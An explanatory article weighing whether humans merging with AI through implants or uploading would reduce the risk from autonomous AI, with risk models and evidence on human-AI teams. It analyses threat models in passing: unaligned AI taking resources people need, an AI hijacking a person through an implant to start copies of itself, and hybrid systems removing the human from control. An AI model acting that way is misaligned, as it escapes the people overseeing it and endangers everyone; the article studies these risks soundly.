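# Autonomous AI as a risk that merging humans with AI leaves open

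## What merging with AI means and what it was meant to achieve

Merging with AI is the idea that people should join their minds to artificial intelligence (AI), through brain implants or by moving their minds onto computers, instead of letting AI develop separately from them. Its best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink; Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI; and Ray Kurzweil, a futurist and Google researcher. Musk and Altman have both presented it as a way for humanity to survive machines far more intelligent than people. A common-sense objection is that even if some people merge with AI, others can still build AI that has no human in it. The strength of this objection depends on what merging means and whom it should protect.

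### Basic terms

An autonomous AI system pursues goals through long tasks without a human as a working part of it. A person may set the task and read the result, but the system takes the steps in between. A coding agent that works through the night is autonomous, unlike a program that suggests the next word to a typist. Superintelligence is AI far more intelligent than any human.

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman sets the high standard of a robust guarantee that AI systems will act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of a highly capable but badly aligned system is the social media feed. Its algorithms are very good at working out what will keep a person scrolling, but they do it at the expense of what that person wants from life.

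A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Vance's LIFE magazine story *The Merge* describes how Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received one in January 2024. An accident had paralyzed him from the neck down. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot then sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, a part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes read the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and the implant sends these readings wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the computer's cursor by thinking about where it should go.

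An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a human mind that runs as software by copying the workings of a brain. Nobody has made one. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) counts uploads as a new species and points out that, unlike humans, they would have no body, would not age and could pass their memories to others.

An augmented human is anyone whose mental abilities have been raised by technology, whether through implants, genetic methods or uploading. A merged human is an augmented human whose thinking is joined to an AI system, through an implant or similar device, so closely that the two act as one. Someone with a gene edit for better memory would be augmented but not merged.

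### Three things called merging

The word "merge" is used too broadly. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the blogger niplav looked in 2021 for a public explanation of what merging with an AI would involve, found none, and thought it worrying that a whole company was based on the idea. Most uses of the word fall into one of three groups.

Merging with AI can mean connecting a living brain to an AI system through a brain-computer interface (BCI), with so much information passing between them that the person experiences the AI's thinking as their own. Musk calls this a "tertiary layer", on top of the limbic system (roughly, the emotional brain) and the cortex (the reasoning brain). Some brain links are less ambitious. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, describes work at the startup Conduit on a headband that turns thoughts into text without surgery,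 and predicts that AI will become "a natural, joyful extension of you". But in Bashkansky's sketch of a working morning in 2027, an AI agent has already spent more than a day on a research problem before the wearer glances at its plots and thinks of some corrections. That agent is still autonomous AI, and the headband serves as an input device, much like a very good keyboard.

In **replacement or uploading**, artificial parts gradually take over the brain's functions, or a computer runs a copy of the whole brain. The person need not be attached to a separate AI, because the person has become software. niplav describes a spectrum from biological humans through users of brain-computer interfaces and uploads to AI systems that merely imitate humans. Speed and integration with computers increase along this spectrum, while trustworthiness tends to fall. niplav would trust an imitation much less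 than an upload in unfamiliar situations.

In a loose sense, merging with AI can mean **everyday reliance on AI tools**, which is already common. Altman wrote in *The Merge* in 2017 that the merger had begun some years earlier, with phones that direct people's days and feeds that set their moods, and that it might go no further than everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a physical connection matters less than the new abilities a person gains from a laptop and a language model. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* disagrees, arguing that some people already have intimate relationships with AI and have not merged with anything.

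The objection about autonomous AI is aimed mainly at brain links and uploading. Relying on AI tools hardly even promises to eliminate AI as a separate thing, because the AI stays in a data center and can run without its user. The line between a tool and a brain link is blurred, though. According to niplav, a person at a keyboard can probably do everything with a computer that someone with a brain-computer interface can, only more slowly. Musk's case for merging depends on the opposite idea, that enough speed turns using an AI into being one.

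### The case for merging

Musk made that case most fully to the writer Tim Urban, whose explainer for Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, appeared in 2017. Musk had spent years warning about AI, with "clearly no impact", and had concluded that someone would build superintelligence whatever he said. He argued that the bandwidth between people and machines, the amount of information that can pass between them in a given time, is too low. People take in a good deal through their eyes but put out very little; on a phone they move two thumbs. If an AI thought vastly faster than its user, the user would be too slow to communicate with it, and the AI would in effect carry on alone. The more the AI is "other", Musk told Urban, the more likely it is to turn on people, since nobody knows how to ensure that separate and far more intelligent systems have goals that suit humanity.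 With enough bandwidth, the AI would no longer be separate. It would relate to the cortex as the cortex now relates to the limbic system, and disagreeing with it would feel like arguing with oneself.

Musk said the alternative to merging was life as something like a house cat, and that this would be a good outcome. He thought superintelligence must not get too far ahead of the interface. He had rejected genetic enhancement as too slow, since a child takes twenty years to grow up. When Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than the brain it was linked to, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct".

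The plan also had a political aim. Musk did not want one company or person to own the most powerful AI, and he imagined "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" deciding the future together, each a check on the others. This would require a great many people to merge with AI and together control most of the world's AI power.

Altman reached a similar conclusion without relying on bandwidth. He reasoned that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one of them can be. He also held that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. He therefore considered a merger "probably our best-case scenario", with everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Otherwise, humans would be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is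 the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Altman ended with a call for worldwide coordination, which he noted "doesn't happen quickly", so a person could not bring about his best case alone by buying an implant.

Kurzweil's motive for merging is growth more than defense. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described a path that starts with tiny devices in the brain that add artificial thinking to biological thinking. The artificial part grows until it does most of the thinking, and at some point the whole mind can move to other hardware. Brain links and uploading are therefore stages of one process, with no sharp boundary between human and machine.

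All three claim that AI stops being a rival once it becomes part of us. Strad explains why that might work: if an AI is part of a person, its motives are bound to that person's more tightly than any programming could bind them. This is the weakest step in the argument, because being connected to something does not give it the same goals. niplav finds Musk's comparison with the limbic system imperfect, since an unaligned AI would be a more intelligent optimizer with different goals, and no part of the brain fits that description well. The cortex and the limbic system also evolved together in one body, and neither can survive by getting rid of the other. An AI system on a server could survive without its human half, and it would have a reason to get rid of that half if their goals differed. niplav concludes that a merger helps only if the AI is already aligned or does not pursue a goal as far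 as it can.

Even if the shared claim is right, it covers only the AI that has become part of somebody.

### Where the three stand in late 2026

Vance presents Musk as still expecting humans and machines to merge, and in June The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026) attributed to him a remark about "superhuman cybernetic abilities". But in October he told the biographer Walter Isaacson, in a conversation published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), that lasting human control is not feasible once machines think a million times better than people. For safety, he now looks to AI that seeks the truth and is curious enough about humanity to want it around, rather than to the merger.

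He went further on December 1, in an interview with Tablet magazine. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese version, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, so that even trillions of people could not keep up. He thinks humans with greatly enhanced brains would still be useful as a backup, in case digital minds turn out to be less robust than they look. His preferred future is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where friendly superintelligent AIs look after humans. Another account of the interview, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), reports that he said the chance of superintelligence destroying all or nearly all of humanity is above zero.

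This is a considerable change from 2017. A friendly guardian is a separate AI, the "other" that the brain link was supposed to abolish, and its friendliness depends on alignment. Musk's use of the bootloader image has also varied. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with his August 2014 tweet hoping that humans were not just a bootloader for AI. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was describing that role as a possible form of success. In the December interview, he again declined to describe people as only a bootloader.

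Altman has backed the idea with money. OpenAI led an investment in his BCI startup, Merge Labs, in January 2026. *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026), a hostile blog post, treats that investment as the commercial point of the whole story. But Altman no longer relies on merging as the answer to dangerous AI. He wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and recommended solving the alignment problem first and then spreading superintelligence widely. He does not think alignment is solved yet. In remarks that Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) reprinted in November, he said it makes him nervous to hear that people believe they have sufficiently solved it.

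Kurzweil has changed least. In September he became an adviser to Subsense, a company that hopes to get magnetically controlled nanoparticles into the brain through the nose. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that the company is still experimenting on mice. Kurzweil said there that the aim is to merge the smartphone with the brain. In Fortune he made a broader claim, that people have put language and purpose into machines and that this is already "a way of us expanding who we are". On that view, an AI with no human in it is also part of us because humans made it. Defining AI this way means it no longer counts as a rival, but does not change what it might do.

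### Protecting the merged and protecting everyone

The case for merging mixes two aims. The first is to protect the people who merge, so that they keep up with AI, stay useful and do not end up as pets. The second is to protect everyone from AI that escapes control. When Musk spoke to Urban, he moved from the second aim to the first within a few sentences, starting with AI whose goals conflict with humanity's interests and ending with a comparison of humans to house cats.

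There are serious doubts about the personal aim itself. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune also quotes, warns that after enough changes "the person who remains may not even be you". Wait But Why suggests that a hacker could use the implant to change someone's opinions without the victim noticing, and niplav fears that an unaligned AI with write access to a brain could take over its owner. These are reasons for an individual to hesitate, but they have little bearing on whether a successful merger would make the rest of the world safer.

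Advocates can treat the two aims as one because they tend to picture humanity merging as a whole. FAI's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) calls this "the assumption of scale". Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* likewise speaks of humans in general when describing how the fusion of man and machine could help them keep their "collective grasp on the world". The advocates' forecasts are more modest. Musk promised the AI extension to "everyone who wants" it, and Altman expects many people to live much as before while "at least some people" plug in. Torres doubts that most people would have the choice, since the owners of the computers would decide who gets in.

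If only some people merge, merging can achieve one of its two aims without the other. A merged engineer may keep her job and understand the new machines better than her neighbors do. But if an autonomous AI that somebody else built shuts down the power grid, she loses power too. The residual risk is the risk from autonomous AI that remains after some people have merged. The objection concerns only this risk, so someone can raise it while accepting that merging works perfectly for those who do it.

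## The objection, premise by premise

The objection to merging as a defense against autonomous AI has four premises:

1. Merging changes only those who merge.
2. AI without a human part can match or beat merged humans.
3. Someone will build such AI.
4. If that AI is unaligned and powerful enough, it can do catastrophic harm, whatever the merged humans want.

If all four premises are true, the alignment problem remains after humans merge with AI, because somebody still has to find out how to make AI with no human in it safe. There is also a coordination problem, in which everyone would do better by acting together but each has a reason to act otherwise or cannot trust the rest. A safe design protects people only if every capable builder either uses it or builds nothing. This coordination problem already exists, with or without merging.

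### Where the objection comes from

Much of the argument is in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, then at the University of Louisville. The survey reviews researchers' proposals for dealing with the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. It sorts the proposals into changes to society, external limits on an AGI, and safety built into the AGI itself. Merging comes under changes to society, in section 3.4, on enhancing human capabilities. The hope is that gains in AGI would be no problem if people could improve themselves to the same level.

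The survey gives several reasons to doubt that they could. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argued that a computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that merging the two would be pointless, since the hybrid would hardly differ from a pure AGI. Kurzweil, who favors merging, agreed that linking brains to computers would keep people level with AGI for only a couple more decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that even uploads would lose to AGI unless they became radically non-human. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought it likely that some AGIs would eventually outperform uploads in every field. One of their reasons is that engineers have to make an AGI easy to modify in order to manage it as a software project, whereas human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify.

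The coordination half of the objection is in a different part of the survey, on regulating research, where Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that one nation's refusal to cooperate might lead to catastrophe. They also reported an argument by the economist James Miller that the more developers there are, the more risks each will take, because each reasons that somebody else might take the risk first. Yet they listed merging with machines among their five most promising proposals for the medium term, next to regulation and confinement, even though they expected merging to stop working at some point.

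A version for the general public followed in 2017. That February, Musk told a summit in Dubai that high-bandwidth links between brains and machines might solve the "control problem and the usefulness problem", as The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) reported. Milford (2017), in *Merging our brains with machines won’t stop the rise of the robot*, published in The Conversation, answered mainly the part about usefulness. Milford argued that people might at first fill gaps in the machine's abilities, such as decisions that depend on context, but that there may be less and less reason to include them as machines improve. In military systems, the natural job for the human is to check that decisions are ethical, but Milford wondered how a brain could check conclusions drawn from more data than any brain can comprehend. Some of the article's examples are now dated,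 such as software that mistakes a person for a bicycle after a tiny change to the picture, but the argument depends on the trend and not on any particular weakness. Milford did not discuss rival builders, so the article supports the second premise but does not address the coordination problem.

### How secure the premises are

The premise that merging changes only those who merge is about the direct effects of the procedure. An implant in one person's head does not change a server in another country. Merged people may later govern AI, keep ahead of it or work out how to align it, and the main replies to the objection depend on their doing so, but the procedure does not guarantee any of these outcomes.

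The second premise is that removing the human from a merged system would make it stronger. The reason is the human bottleneck, the limit that the slowest human step sets on how fast or how well a human-AI system works. If the person has to understand and approve each step, the system moves at the person's pace. If the person approves steps without checking them, the system can keep up with its rivals, but it is then effectively autonomous AI. niplav expects the AI to hold the pair back while it is worse than people at a task, and the person to hold it back once the AI is better. Besides limiting speed, keeping a person involved means that somebody or something has to translate the AI's increasingly alien abstractions into human concepts.

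*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) puts a similar idea into a formula. In simplified notation, H is a person's own ability, M is the most that a brain-machine add-on can contribute, and A(t) is the ability of AI at time t. The add-on stops being enough once A(t) > H + M, which must happen eventually if AI keeps growing exponentially while M has a ceiling. Because this result follows directly from the assumptions about growth and the ceiling, it restates the premise more than it supports it. The paper's remedy is brain organoids, small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, alone or combined with electronic add-ons. Organoids could contribute more as they get larger, but the risk to the person's identity also grows.

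Merged humans could also escape the bottleneck if the human part grew along with the rest. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that a prosthetic extension with the same basic architecture as the brain might integrate with it gradually and leave the person roughly human-like, with the same values. Nobody knows how to build such an extension, and it would have to keep pace with AI whose designers don't care whether it resembles a brain.

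The objection can hold even if autonomous AI never matches the best merged humans. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI could be dangerous without being much more intelligent than people, because it can copy itself and its copies may coordinate better than people do. If attacking is easier than defending, a somewhat less capable system could still do enormous damage.

The premise that someone will build autonomous AI is a forecast about what companies and governments will do, and evidence could overturn it. But advocates of merging would find it awkward to deny, because Musk's case for merging starts from it.

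The last premise requires the AI to be unaligned and powerful, but not hostile. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so an AGI that is merely indifferent to people might take what they need to live. Someone who expects alignment to be easy, or who thinks no AI will ever have that much power, can reject the objection here, but would also have little reason to merge with AI for protection.

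### Insufficient, useless or harmful

Critics draw conclusions of very different strength from these four premises. The mildest is that merging is not enough, because some risk from autonomous AI remains afterwards and something else has to deal with it. The premises support this conclusion, but they do not show that merging is useless or that it makes things worse.

Calling merging useless means claiming that the risk would be just as high if nobody merged. That claim requires the further premise that merged people don't affect whether others build autonomous AI, how safe it is or how much harm it can do. Yampolskiy came close to this view in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he argued that AI improves while the human brain stays the same, so the human part of a cyborg becomes "nothing but a bottleneck". He predicted that the system would eventually remove the human part from control,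 openly or in effect. But he granted that cyborgs may have certain advantages at first, and people could use that time to make AI safer.

niplav's calculation points the same way. If an interface makes people twice as good at supervising AI, the gain is gone once the AI is twice as fast or intelligent. A gain that runs out is still worth something while it lasts, and niplav, who began as a skeptic, ended up valuing research on brain-computer interfaces for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before.

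The claim that merging makes things worse needs evidence of harm from merging itself. One such harm would be an AI hijacking a person through the implant, which niplav fears and Fortune (2022) considered possible. The AI could then make that person start more copies of it on bigger computers. Implants would also help the people who make AI more capable, as well as those who make it safe. If implants raise intelligence without raising wisdom, niplav expects their widespread use to have no net benefit. Sotala and Yampolskiy had the same worry about cognitive enhancement in general, because a humanity that is better at solving problems is also better at inventing dangerous technologies.

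These arguments are serious but independent of the objection. A hijacked implant would be dangerous even if nobody built AI outside people's heads. Someone who wants to show that merging is harmful has to estimate such dangers and compare them with the benefits.

### Hard cases

If everyone merged, there would be no outsiders for the first premise to apply to, but merged people could still build separate AI systems, as ordinary people do now. They might also copy the AI half of somebody's mind and run it alone. A universal merger would help only if it changed what people wanted to build, or let them watch one another closely enough to prevent autonomous AI from being built. In earlier work that the survey cites, Sotala considered an extreme version in which artificial links join many brains much as the two hemispheres of one brain are joined, until most people are no longer distinct individuals.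 A single worldwide mind would have nobody to coordinate with, but it would still have to align any autonomous AI it created.

A merged group that controlled all the advanced chips would have a better answer. The writer Gwern Branwen, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argued that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive, centralized chip factories, which are easy to regulate and impossible to develop in secret. If nobody else could get the chips, nobody else could build the AI, and the third premise would be false for everyone outside the group. But an unmerged government that controlled the chips would get the same protection, so merging matters only if it explains how the group gained or kept control. The group would also have to deal with chips already in use elsewhere and with better software that needs fewer of them. Everyone else would have to trust the group not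 to build dangerous AI itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy raised this problem about a research team that uploaded before anyone else, which might have tremendous power and would need to be extremely trustworthy.

Merging might instead remove the wish for autonomous AI. niplav mentions the possibility of implants making people so intelligent that artificial superintelligence would be unnecessary. This would be the most complete answer, because there would be no project to stop. But nobody able to build such AI could still want it, including people who refuse an implant or cannot get one. They would also have to not want it for work such as high-speed trading, where algorithms decide within fractions of a second, too fast to consult a person. Most likely only some builders would lose interest.

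### How much risk remains

A simple model shows what a partial success would be worth. Suppose there are n projects building autonomous AI, each with the same chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. One project avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe, the residual risk, is therefore

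1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 projects and a 2% chance for each, the total is about 64%. If merging leads 40 projects to stop, it falls to about 18%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values of n or p, but they show how merging can be very useful and still insufficient. To get the total below 5%, 48 of the 50 projects would have to stop.

| Projects remaining | Chance of catastrophe for each | Total risk |
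|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 64% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |

Making all 50 projects five times as safe does as much good as stopping 40 of them. Merged researchers who found a better alignment method and gave it away could therefore achieve as much as merged politicians who closed most of the laboratories. The last two rows show what happens if p changes along with n. Miller's argument implies that fewer competitors would take fewer risks, which would lower the total further. But if the remaining ten projects were rushing to catch up with merged rivals, they might take more risks, and much of the benefit would disappear.

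The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Real projects share methods, staff and hardware, so if one fails, others may well fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, either all of them cause a catastrophe or none do. The total risk is then 2% however many projects there are, so stopping 40 does not reduce it.

As an intermediate case, suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is hard and each project has a 20% chance of disaster, and a 90% chance that alignment is easy and no project fails. Each project's overall chance of disaster is still 2%, but the total risk is about 10% with 50 projects and about 9% with ten. This correlation makes the total much smaller than in the independent model, but it also makes stopping some of the projects much less useful. If failures have a common cause, the merged would do better to work on that cause.

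The count n includes every attempt over the period of danger. A project that starts ten years after the merger counts as much as one running today, so stopping 40 current projects does little good if 40 new ones replace them. The model also assigns no risk to the projects that stop, which leaves out any dangers from the merger that stopped them.

### Two dangerous transitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the danger of the remedy itself in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether it would be safer for uploads to arrive before AI. He argued that uploads would not keep AI from arriving later. Mature AI would be the more powerful technology, so people would still have the means and a reason to develop it. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, first to uploads and then to AI. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organization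 80,000 Hours, restates the argument and concludes that the total risk could be higher if uploads come first.

On the other hand, *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, lists his reasons for thinking the transition to AI might be safer in a world that already had uploads. Uploads would be fast and numerous, so the gap between the AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. The project that led in uploading might also gain time to develop AI with little disturbance from competitors. Bostrom thought having uploads first would probably reduce the risk from AI, but that it was very unclear whether this would make up for the risk from the uploads.

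Salamon was more hopeful in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman. She called uploading "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can do it faster. A world of uploads would eventually settle into something else, such as extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion (a rapid series of self-improvements by AI) that people might or might not control. She still thought uploads probably improved the odds of a good outcome. She was least certain whether anyone could make uploads come first.

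The same reasoning applies to merging. Let a be the risk of catastrophe from merging itself, b the later risk from autonomous AI if nobody merges, and b′ that later risk if people do merge and survive it. Merging makes the world safer only when

(1 − a)(1 − b′) > 1 − b.

The left side is the chance of getting through both transitions, and the right side is the chance of getting through one. If a is 5% and b is 20%, b′ must fall below about 15.8% for merging to reduce the total risk. If merging lowered it only to 18%, autonomous AI would be less dangerous, but the total risk would rise from 20% to about 22%.

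Solving for b′ gives a threshold of (b − a)/(1 − a), so the test gets easier to pass as the danger from AI grows. With a still at 5% and b at 50%, merging reduces the total risk if it lowers the later risk to below about 47.4%. With b at 6%, it has to lower the later risk to below about 1%. If a is as large as b, merging cannot reduce the total risk even if it makes autonomous AI perfectly safe. Bostrom similarly concluded that pursuing uploads first should attract only people who are quite pessimistic about ordinary humans' ability to handle AI.

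Merging with a living brain differs from uploading in ways that affect each of these numbers. The risk a may be lower in one respect, because a merged human still has the brain that their motives came from, while an upload might fail to reproduce its original's motives, as Bostrom warned. But an implant could be hijacked.

There is less reason to expect a large fall in b′. Much of the hope for uploads comes from copying them and running them at high speed, and nobody can do either with a living brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy favored uploading over other kinds of enhancement partly because the speed of the biological part would limit anyone who kept it.

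Uploads could in principle arrive before powerful AI, but a person cannot merge with a powerful AI until somebody has built it. The AI would therefore exist before the merger, and its makers or anyone who stole it could run it without a human. The transition to autonomous AI might then begin before the transition to merged humans is over, in which case merging would have little time to make the AI transition safer.

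## Whether keeping a human in the system makes it weaker

A person and an AI system working as one can be weaker than the AI system alone. The objection's second premise, that AI without a human part can match or beat merged humans, depends on this. niplav points out that a pair held back by its human half might still do better than the person alone, partly because the interface makes the person more intelligent. It would lose only to AI systems with no human in them.

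### The dilemma for hybrids

Sotala and Yampolskiy collected doubts from de Garis, Kurzweil and Moravec that together pose a dilemma. A hybrid stays human if it does most of its thinking in the brain, but then it falls behind. To keep up, it has to do nearly all of its thinking in the machine, which makes it a machine with only a small human part.

As a way out, Sotala and Yampolskiy suggested an extension built like the brain. But engineers could also connect people to programs very unlike a brain. Such programs could substantially change how the original brain works, and competition may favor them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported Bostrom's speculation that people might hand over one skill after another to external modules that are not conscious, until they no longer experience anything. Modules that alter their users' values could be so useful that those users outcompete uploads who refuse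 them.

It may also be hard to make the human part more capable. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom the survey cites, compared this to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers while keeping it alive and healthy. That would be much harder than working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747.

### What a small human share costs

A formula from computer engineering shows how quickly the dilemma becomes severe. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a person would need one unit of time for a whole job. The person keeps a share h of the work and gives the rest to a machine that is k times as fast. The human part takes h and the machine's part takes (1 − h)/k, so

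speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

If h is 5% and k is 100, the job takes 0.05 + 0.0095 = 0.0595 units of time, a speed-up of about 17. AI that did the whole job itself would be 100 times as fast as the person. The hybrid's speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, which is 20, however fast the AI is.

Now suppose an implant triples the speed of the human part. That part then takes h/3, and the overall speed-up rises to about 38. The improvement is large, but the hybrid is still far slower than the AI alone, and the gap widens as machines get faster.

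| Machine's speed-up | Hybrid, 5% human | Same hybrid with implant | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 38 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 57 | 1,000 |

If the implant multiplies the person's speed by s, AI alone is 1 + h(k/s − 1) times as fast as the hybrid. For a given human share h, the gap depends only on the ratio k/s, so a threefold increase in the machine's speed cancels the effect of an implant that triples the person's speed. This is niplav's point that an interface offers only a constant-factor improvement. To keep the hybrid competitive, implants would have to improve as fast as the machines do.

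The other way to close the gap is to shrink h, the human share of the work. With k at 100 and no implant, the hybrid reaches 90% of the AI's speed only if h is at most about 0.11%. By that standard, de Garis's negligible human part would be a little over one hour of work in a job that would take a person 1,000 hours.

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the AI could do the human share as well as the person. If the AI cannot do that 5% at all, it never finishes the job alone, so the hybrid does better. Letting the person and the machine work at the same time makes little difference, raising the speed-up only from 17-fold to 20-fold. Hiring more people helps with a large number of separate jobs, but it doesn't shorten a single chain of decisions in which each depends on the last.

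Speed can also make up for mistakes. With h at 5% and k at 100, AI alone is about six times as fast as the hybrid. It could fail five times out of six, start again after each failure, and still finish as early on average as a hybrid that never fails. This works for tasks such as finding a mathematical proof, where a failed attempt does little harm and can be detected by checking, but not for surgery.

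### Ten bits per second

Musk planned to widen the bottleneck with a direct link to the brain. This could speed up the human part many times over if people think much faster than they can type or speak. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people do not think that fast. They estimate that human behavior carries about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options.

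Zheng and Meister's simplest example is an expert typist, who writes about two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Because the fingers might be the limit, they also looked at blindfolded speedcubing, in which a contestant memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record-setting contestant memorized his in 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits per second with hardly any movement. Other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects, so 10 is a rough order of magnitude. The senses, by comparison, take in about a billion bits per second.

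Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could just use a telephone. If they are right, the delay comes from forming the next thought, so a faster connection would do little to shorten the human part of the job.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints with ten positions each and ten readings a second (14 × log₂10 × 10 ≈ 465).

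These objections do little to support merging. A merged engineer is supposed to contribute deliberate judgment, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the results for conscious tasks "airtight". Unconscious control might matter more for someone steering a robot body.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) is less pessimistic. All the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that an implant might reach. The size of that stream is unknown. But Jiang also points out that reading more of the brain would pick up words that a person considered and rejected, or actions that they prepared and then cancelled. The person would have to take time to confirm which of these they meant.

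A person who makes choices at a low rate can still have a lot of influence. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 options, so a person could steer a great deal each second if the AI had already narrowed the problem to the right options. But the person would then have to trust the AI's selection, because checking it is slow. Listening to a million words of an AI system's working notes would take more than 100 hours at 160 words a minute, which Zheng and Meister give as a comfortable pace.

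### Experiments with human-AI teams

Many experiments have compared teams of people and AI with each working alone, but none has joined the two with an implant. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, the study expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

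The teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. As the bottleneck argument predicts, the result depended heavily on which was better. The teams beat people by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. Participants saw an AI system's prediction and then made the decision themselves.

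| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied. The losses may therefore come partly from letting the person decide even when the AI is better at the task.

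The experiments are now old, and most tested AI that did not generate text or images. The pattern also did not hold throughout the sample, since the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

An October 2026 update again found a loss, this time with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes include a result for the AI alone, so the second figure is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. That interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the update gives no good reason to think the loss has grown. The update also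 left out work still awaiting peer review, so it provides little evidence about the most recent models.

Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This result favors dividing the work over a merger in which both take part in every thought. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their comparison does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

Many well-known successes of working with AI do not show whether keeping a human in the system makes it weaker, because they lack a comparison with AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites gains of about 30% or more for inexperienced customer-support workers, and a 26% rise in the number of tasks that software developers completed. These figures show that AI helps people, but a company deciding whether to keep those people needs to know whether they improve on what the AI would do alone.

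Evidence from medicine suggests that keeping people in the system can make it more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than medical professionals alone or AI alone, because the two made different errors that partly cancelled out. The researchers combined the answers, so no doctor had to judge when to overrule the AI.

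Weaker partners can improve on a stronger one's decisions, but they can also make them worse if they are not accurate enough. Suppose an AI system and two doctors vote on a diagnosis, the majority wins, and their errors are independent. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each doctor 80%, the group is right about 93% of the time. If each doctor is right only 70% of the time, the group is right about 87% of the time and would do better to follow the AI.

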